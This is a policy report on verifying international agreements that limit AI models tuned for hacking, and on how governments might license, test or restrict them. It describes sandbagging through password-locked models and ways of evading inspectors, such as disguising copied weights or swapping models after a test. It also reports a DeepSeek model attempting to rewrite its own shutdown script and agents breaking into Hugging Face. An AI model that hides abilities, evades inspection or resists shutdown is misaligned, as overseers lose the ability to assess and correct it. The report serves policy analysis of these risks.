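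MIRI's draft, written to prevent superintelligence, would restrain AI hacking differently, by banning large new models. The ban would stop developers from building better base models, which have recently added more hacking skill than tuning has. The draft's limit on further training might also cover a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, depending on how much computing Moonshot used to make it from K3. But governments would have to give up most progress in general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, so governments would still face today's open models.

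### Training logs

Harack and colleagues describe a way for a developer to prove how it made a model. During training, the developer records the data, the settings and copies of the weights at different points. It gives inspectors hashes of these records as they are made, so that it cannot later replace them with false ones. An inspector can then start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and check that the result matches the next saved copy, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

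This builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme for checking rules on large training runs. Repeating a large run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would need to check samples of it. They could repeat the worked example in full for a few hundred dollars. Because tuning runs are so small, they are easy to check once someone has declared them, though hard to find otherwise.

Inspectors would need the base model's weights to repeat the training. If the base model is closed, its weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where software could check the records without showing them to either side. Some AI chips can already hide data from the machine's operator while proving which program ran. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing can't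 be verified today, but could be within a few years of serious work.

A log of how a developer made one model cannot show that the developer made no others. The secret unit could submit an accurate log for a defensive model and none for the offensive one.

### Tests on a submitted model

A model's score on a hacking test is only a minimum estimate of its hacking ability. Harack and colleagues point out that users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release.

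A dishonest developer could also hide abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could train a model to write exploits only when the request contains a secret password and to fail otherwise. An inspector could try to bring out the hidden skill by fine-tuning the model, but a good enough password lock may leave no visible trace of the skill for the training to strengthen.

The developer might also pass the test with one model and then use another. Harack and colleagues propose sending the working chips a random query that only a machine with the declared model already in memory could answer in time, perhaps within 50 milliseconds. Loading a model takes seconds or longer, so a machine running a different one would miss the deadline. Engineers still have to design a suitable query, and the method would cover only chips the inspectors knew about.

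Testing only one model leaves another gap when a system combines several. An inspector who tested only the larger model in Du and colleagues' experiment would miss the help it got from the tuned planner. Harack and colleagues list such combinations among the unsolved problems of model testing.

### Comparing weights

To enforce a ban on derivatives, inspectors would need to know whether one model came from another. A hash cannot show this, because any tuning changes it. Harack and colleagues also discuss fingerprints and a registry of models, but these identify models that inspectors have already seen. Inspectors would instead have to compare the two models' weights.

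Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights do not match position by position. A tuned copy starts from the base model's weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. If two files nearly match in billions of positions, the match is not plausibly a coincidence. An adapter has few weights to compare, but it works properly only with the model it was trained on.

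Someone who expected a comparison of weights could disguise a copied model, for example by reordering its internal processing units and adjusting the connections to match. The model would behave the same, but a simple comparison would miss the copy. Better software might be able to undo the reordering. Distillation, which trains a new model only on another model's answers, would be harder to detect because the two models need not have similar weights.

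To check whether one model was built from another, an inspector needs the weights of both. Anyone can compare a published model with Qwen, but checking whether a secret model came from GPT-6 Astra would require access to that model and OpenAI's weights. Even a clear match would show only where the model came from. Most models built from Qwen have nothing to do with hacking, so inspectors would still have to test the model or see its training data.

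### Whistleblowers and interviews

Inspectors may be unable to tell a project's purpose from its chips or weights, but someone inside the project can explain it. Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers and interviews to enforce their proposed restrictions on AI research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research, so governments could keep track of many of them.

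Security tuning requires skills that are less rare, and a team as small as Li and colleagues' can do it. A small team has fewer people who might talk, and intelligence agencies choose staff partly for their ability to keep secrets. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up personnel-based checks fairly quickly, but they consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

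A credible report could lead to an inspection of a suspected site. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council made up of the United States and China approves such inspections, and its decisions generally need both members' consent. Unless the treaty made an exception, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities.

### Declared products, public releases and secret models

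A commercial product that its developer has declared would be the easiest to verify, because everyone would know that the model existed and who had made it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI could show inspectors the training log, let them test both the tuned model and its base model, and prove which version its customers use. Protecting trade secrets would take some effort, and inspectors would have to check the vetting of customers separately. Even so, governments could begin with supervised tests at the company's offices while engineers worked on the neutral data centre.

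Inspectors need no permission to look for public releases, though finding them takes more searching. They could scan the main hosting sites for new models, compare weights to identify those derived from capable open models, and test those for refusals and hacking skill. They would miss files that people exchanged privately. When they found a release, they could ask the publisher's government to act, and they could show the other parties if it repeatedly failed to do so. This might be enough to verify a rule on what governments must do about public releases.

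Verifying that a state has no secret model is much harder. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove it lacks one. Inspectors can sometimes address this by accounting for a scarce input. If they knew how many chips a country had and what nearly all of them were doing, they would know that little capacity remained for a secret project.

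Accounting for chip use could work for training a leading model but not for tuning. A country with a million AI chips has 24 million GPU-hours a day. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, the remaining 24,000 would be enough for more than 100 tuning runs a day like the one in the worked example.

Random checks would not help much either. Harack and colleagues suggest them for catching someone who splits a large training run into a thousand small jobs, since inspectors would probably come across at least one of them. A tuning project may need only one small job, which inspectors examining a random 1% of all jobs would miss 99 times out of 100.

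The hopeful findings about verification mainly concern large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses rules on large-scale development and deployment. Harack and colleagues think AI is much easier to verify than cyber weapons, because even moderately important AI systems cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train, while a cyber weapon can be made on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. Once a capable model's weights are public, a security-tuned version is more like the cyber weapon, because the expensive training has already been done. They conclude that fine-tuning is "nearly impossible to fully govern" if weights have spread widely.

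Verification has a better chance with closed models. If copies of the strongest ones existed only at a few known sites, inspectors could monitor those sites and check every change to the weights. A state would then have to steal a copy or deceive the inspectors to tune one secretly. But the inspectors would have to stay permanently, because the state could also order its own company to do the tuning. They would have to be at OpenAI's data centres as well as those of its Chinese competitors.

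Developers might also be able to make open models that resist tuning, so that changing one would take about as much computing as training a new one. If this worked, chip monitoring would become useful again. Harack and colleagues report some early success but think researchers need to do much more work. But this resistance would make it harder for users to correct a model's faults, and for inspectors to use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities. Developers could not add it to copies of Qwen or Kimi K3 that people already have.

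### What inspecting a state's model would expose

Even a state that had declared its security-tuned models might refuse to let foreigners examine them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, and a hacking model is especially sensitive. Its training data might include security flaws that an intelligence agency had found and kept secret. A foreign inspector who saw them could tell their own government, which could then repair its systems or exploit the flaws itself. The model's test results could also show which defences the agency could breach.

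Inspectors of security-tuned models would face the same problem as arms inspectors, who may need access to secrets that the inspected party wants to protect. Harack and colleagues describe how Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspections of Iraq because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because offensive and defensive biology look so similar that inspectors would need access to the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies.

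The tests could also give away the inspectors' secrets. If inspectors checked whether a model could exploit a flaw that only their own government knew about, they would reveal the flaw to the state they were inspecting. Inspectors could also misuse a test to gather intelligence. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspector who secretly tests whether a military model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. An inspector could similarly include one foreign ministry's software in a hacking test to learn whether the model can break into it.

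A neutral data centre would reduce these risks. The state would supply its encrypted model and the inspectors their encrypted tests. Both sides would see only an agreed result, such as whether the model scored above a limit. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without states exposing their secrets.

But each side would still need to know that the other's software did only what they had agreed, without being able to read it. Harack and colleagues suggest using assessors from neutral countries or developing public programs to check the secret tests, but acknowledge that neither fully solves the problem. The parties could instead use a public test such as ExploitGym, but a state could then train its model to do badly on those tasks.

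Harack and colleagues suggest a simpler protection, which is to let inspectors examine some records only after an agreed period. This might suit hacking models fairly well, because a secret software flaw loses much of its value once the software's maker fixes it. An agency could submit a model a year after making it, when many of the flaws in its training data would no longer be secret. But if the model broke the agreement, the agency would already have had a year to use it.

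## Why governments might join or refuse

A government can accept an agreement it cannot fully verify if it would give up little by joining or a rival would gain little by cheating. It also has to prefer a limit on models to other ways of reducing AI-assisted attacks. Governments and researchers currently support three broad policies: licensing security-tuned models, setting conditions on the release of capable base models, and leaving models unrestricted while punishing misuse and helping defenders.

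### Licensing security-tuned models

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that offensive AI agents should be restricted rather than banned, because they are useful but dangerous. Under their proposal, testers would measure each version's skill and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run. The strongest versions would run only inside cyber ranges that copy real systems but have no internet connection, and tamper-evident logs would record every action. Penetration testers and security researchers could keep using such models, which they would lose under a ban.

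The paper leaves open whether a government should run these tiers. Among governments, China has come closest to proposing a licence. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's October draft covers 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict tools for finding flaws, and Chinese companies need a licence to export restricted technology.

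The main objection to licensing is that it would not address most of the danger. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra already hack better than many security-tuned ones, and criminals can download open models. Zhuo and colleagues themselves write that access controls stop working once capable models are widely available, and that restricted models can leak.

Supporters can answer the point about Astra by basing the licence on a model's measured skill, whether or not it has been tuned. Their answer on open models is weaker. They can argue that a licence delays public access to the best hacking models by the few months open developers need to catch up. Defenders could use that time to find and repair flaws, but they would have to do so again with each new generation of models.

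### Conditions on releasing base models

In *Beyond the binary* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods. CFG suggests using safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports them with evidence and argument.

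CFG's best example of the need for a common standard is from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially risky in chemical, biological and nuclear subjects. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight model R1 with minimal restrictions, and it scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on combined capability tests. Those tests did not measure the risks that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less dangerous than the comparison suggests. But one company's caution does little if a competitor publishes a similar model.

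DeepSeek has since adopted conditions of its own. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy of 3 December requires one approval for offering a model online and another for publishing the weights. The two decisions differ because people who download the weights don't get the provider's filters. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those filters and 12% of the time with them.

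Conditions on release would burden many harmless users. CFG cites a 2024 estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, though it concedes there is little direct evidence for open-weight AI. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe could also stop publication altogether, because they cannot test every way someone might later modify it.

DeepSeek's policy suggests a more practical standard. The company will compare each candidate model with the strongest open model already available and with the leading closed models that customers can use online. If a new model adds little to what attackers can already get, withholding it would protect few people.

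But a rule based only on this comparison would become weaker over time. Suppose it allowed each developer to exceed the best open model by five points on a hacking test. If four companies released models in turn, each scoring five points above the last, attackers would gain 20 points even though every company had followed the rule. Governments would also need a fixed upper limit, and they would probably argue about where to set it.

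### Leaving models free and helping defenders

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of the third policy. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But his administration departed from the policy in June, when it imposed the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

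Executive Order 14409 rejects mandatory licensing and contains several measures for defenders. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* lists an office to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, funding for AI tools that detect flaws, and easier access to such tools for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Zhuo and colleagues explain why defenders need this help. Until recently, a sophisticated attack took so much skilled work that criminals reserved it for valuable targets. An AI agent can adapt an attack to thousands of ordinary targets, and the criminal can profit even if it rarely succeeds, so small firms that were never worth a human hacker's time could become worth attacking. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $1 and a successful one earns $5,000, the criminal breaks even with one success in 5,000 attempts.

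The paper argues that the usual safeguards cannot prevent this, partly because people can strip them from open models. Removing exploits from the training data also does not remove a model's general ability to reason about code, and filters on its answers can miss an attack made up of many harmless-looking steps.

Zhuo and colleagues therefore want defenders to train agents that attack copies of their own systems. The records of these attacks would show which weaknesses a criminal might use. Defenders could use the records to write patches and tests that check whether a flaw has returned. They could also use the records to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and developers could release those agents to everyone.

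Events since February have supported the paper's prediction. The paper responded to the view that attackers might make little use of AI agents, but by November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting a marked rise in attacks that used them. The paper's table of leading results lists a score of 28.9% on CyberGym, and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June.

However, their argument supports only part of the third policy. They make a strong case for equipping defenders, but they would restrict the best offensive agents rather than leave all models unrestricted. Their plan for defense-only agents is also doubtful, because someone with such an agent's weights could train it to attack.

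Better tools may also fail to protect defenders. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out in Rosen and O'Brien's collection that hospitals and similar organisations have tight budgets and small security teams. A powerful model may find many flaws that such a team has no time to repair. Punishing attackers helps only when police can identify and reach them.

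Kraprayoon proposes building tools that suit each organisation's work, testing them in realistic conditions and sending technical staff to install them. This would cost money and take time, but unlike the other two policies, it requires no agreement with rivals, and it protects against attacks whatever model the attacker uses. A government could adopt it alongside a limit on models.

### What governments would give up

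Intelligence agencies and armed forces want security-tuned models because much of their hacking work is the same as a criminal's or a penetration tester's. They look for a flaw, write an exploit and move through a network unnoticed. A model that does this in hours lets them attack more targets with the same staff. They also want early access to commercial models. Theo Bearman, another IAPS researcher, suggests that the US government use its 30 days with a new model for defensive work as well as testing.

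Each of these agencies would lose more from a limit on state use than from a limit on companies. If commercial models disappeared, an agency could still tune an open model itself. It might even benefit from a limit on companies, because criminals and weaker states would have worse tools while it kept its own.

Other parts of the same government depend on AI for defence. Attackers recently broke into systems at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers used AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. The British budget has added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers responsible for those services will be reluctant to accept a rule that takes good models away from them.

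Countries without leading AI companies have another reason to protect open models. In June their organisations lost access to Fable 5 because of one letter from the US Commerce Secretary. Once an organisation has downloaded an open model, nobody can withdraw it. CFG notes that Mistral, the leading French developer, presents open weights as a way for France to depend less on others for AI.

Limits on open weights would hurt China more than the United States. The strongest American models are closed, so a ban on publishing comparable models would hardly restrict the companies that make them. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these companies face cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers can adapt and run themselves. A ban would take that advantage away from the Chinese companies. Even if an American government proposed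 it for security reasons, Beijing could reasonably suspect a commercial motive.

A report published on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees will not reduce that suspicion. According to The Record, it found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairmen call this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommend building up American open models. If American companies released more of these, they would bear more of the burden of any limit on publication.

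American chip controls probably increase China's interest in open weights. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened the controls again in November, including for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A company with too few chips cannot serve many foreign customers, but if it publishes a model, they can run it on their own chips.

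China also has reasons to restrict its best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. The officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

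The October draft suggests a compromise. It would cover transfers of the underlying technology but, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), not foreign customers who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. An account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. This suggests that officials intend to supervise open releases and allow at least some of them.

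The American order in June did nearly the opposite by restricting foreigners' use of a hosted model. A joint agreement would have to reconcile these approaches. China has already begun to register open models, so it might accept registration or testing more readily than a ban on publishing them.

### What governments have proposed so far

Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four aims:

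- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Those standards could include tests of modified models, though the announcement does not mention any. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, so Britain has no domestic rule on modified models to offer other governments as an example.

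On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks. Al Jazeera reports that he wants independent oversight to support the framework. Guterres can bring in countries that smaller groups leave out, but he cannot require any of them to agree.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China, whose governments have authority over nearly all the leading models.

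The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If those standards cover customer approval, an auditor might check how OpenAI approves customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

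The United States and China agreed in May to restart bilateral talks on AI safety. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

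According to former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), such talks also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably learns something about the United States too. This gives both governments a reason to keep talking even if they never agree on a limit, but it also makes each more careful about what it reveals.

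The incident channel could be useful after an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, a quick warning might convince Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

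Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions no such agreement, only Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions cyber operations. A rule on human involvement would still let an officer approve an attack and have a security-tuned model carry it out, and it might not apply to civilian intelligence agencies.

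None of these initiatives has produced a known commitment on modified models. The British announcement and Xinhua's account do not mention such models, and the reported terms of the Paris Call and the White House Accord concern testing, alerts and company controls in general. China's draft export rules come closest because they single out hacking tools. But the reported categories depend on what a tool does, so they do not necessarily distinguish a tuned model from a general-purpose one.

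### Four possible agreements

| Agreement | Whom it would bind | What they would give up | What a cheater would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing security-tuned models | Publishers and hosting sites | Free specialised tools | Little for a state, which could keep private copies anyway |
| Mutual licensing of hosted models | Companies that sell access | Some customers and privacy | Sales, or access for a state's front companies |
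| Shared test of base models before release | Developers of leading open models | Time, and perhaps some releases | Customers and influence abroad |
| Limit on state use | Intelligence agencies and armed forces | Hacking capability | A secret advantage over rivals |

**A ban on publishing security-tuned models** would be the easiest limit for governments to accept. States could still make such models for themselves, and inspectors could look for violations on public websites. A government that tolerated forbidden releases would gain little military advantage, since its rivals could download the models too. The ban would mainly burden researchers and small security firms that use free models such as WhiteRabbitNeo. It would also achieve the least, because attackers could still use strong general-purpose models or tune them privately.

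**Mutual licensing of hosted models** would require each government to license the companies in its territory that sell models with reduced safeguards. Governments would agree on minimum customer checks and tell each other which customers they had removed for misuse. American companies already run most of the access schemes described so far, so they could adapt fairly easily. In return, foreign organisations could get a fairer chance to qualify and some protection against a sudden loss of access.

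A state could cheat by approving a front company for its own hackers. This would mainly help states that can't already get a similar model from a domestic company. Licensing would push some rejected customers towards open models. It would work best among allies that trust each other's police and company registers, and a small group could start without China or Russia.

**A shared test of base models** would address open models more directly. It could work as follows:

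1. Before publication, the developer gives the weights to testers in its own country.
2. The testers remove the model's refusals and train it for hacking, with an agreed budget and several training methods.
3. They measure the result on tasks that the developer has not seen, including working exploits.
4. If the result is below an agreed limit, the developer may publish the original model.

The testers would need to try several methods because one attempt can badly underestimate what others could achieve, as the contrast between gpt-oss and OpenAegis suggests. Testing in the developer's own country would avoid sending unpublished weights to a rival. Other governments could repeat the test once the weights are published.

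They could also check whether the published file was the one the testers had examined. A developer that submitted a weaker model for testing would risk discovery on the day it released the stronger one. But nobody could recall the stronger model once it was published, and the developer might keep the customers it had won. Governments would need penalties large enough to outweigh that gain, such as excluding the company from public contracts in every participating country. Cheating would also endanger the developer's own country, because criminals could use the published model against it.

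China would give up more than the United States under this agreement, since its companies publish more of the leading open models. It might accept the test if American developers of open models faced the same limit, or if the United States offered something in return, such as reliable access to hosted models. The parties could also begin without a limit, sharing test results and letting each government decide how to respond. This would resemble the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects and the separate approval that DeepSeek has already adopted.

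**A limit on state use** could reduce the most capable attacks, but governments would have the weakest incentives to join and comply. Agencies would have to give up tools they value highly. A rival that cheated would gain most when everyone else complied, and inspectors would have little chance of finding its model. Governments with strong hacking units would probably refuse or insist on exceptions that removed most of the limit's effect.

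Governments might accept a narrower promise about targets, such as not using AI agents to attack hospitals or civilian power supplies. A state would lose less by making this promise, and victims could detect a violation, although they would still have to work out who was responsible. A promise to keep a human involved in every attack would be harder to check, because a hospital's security team cannot tell from its logs whether an officer approved the intrusion.
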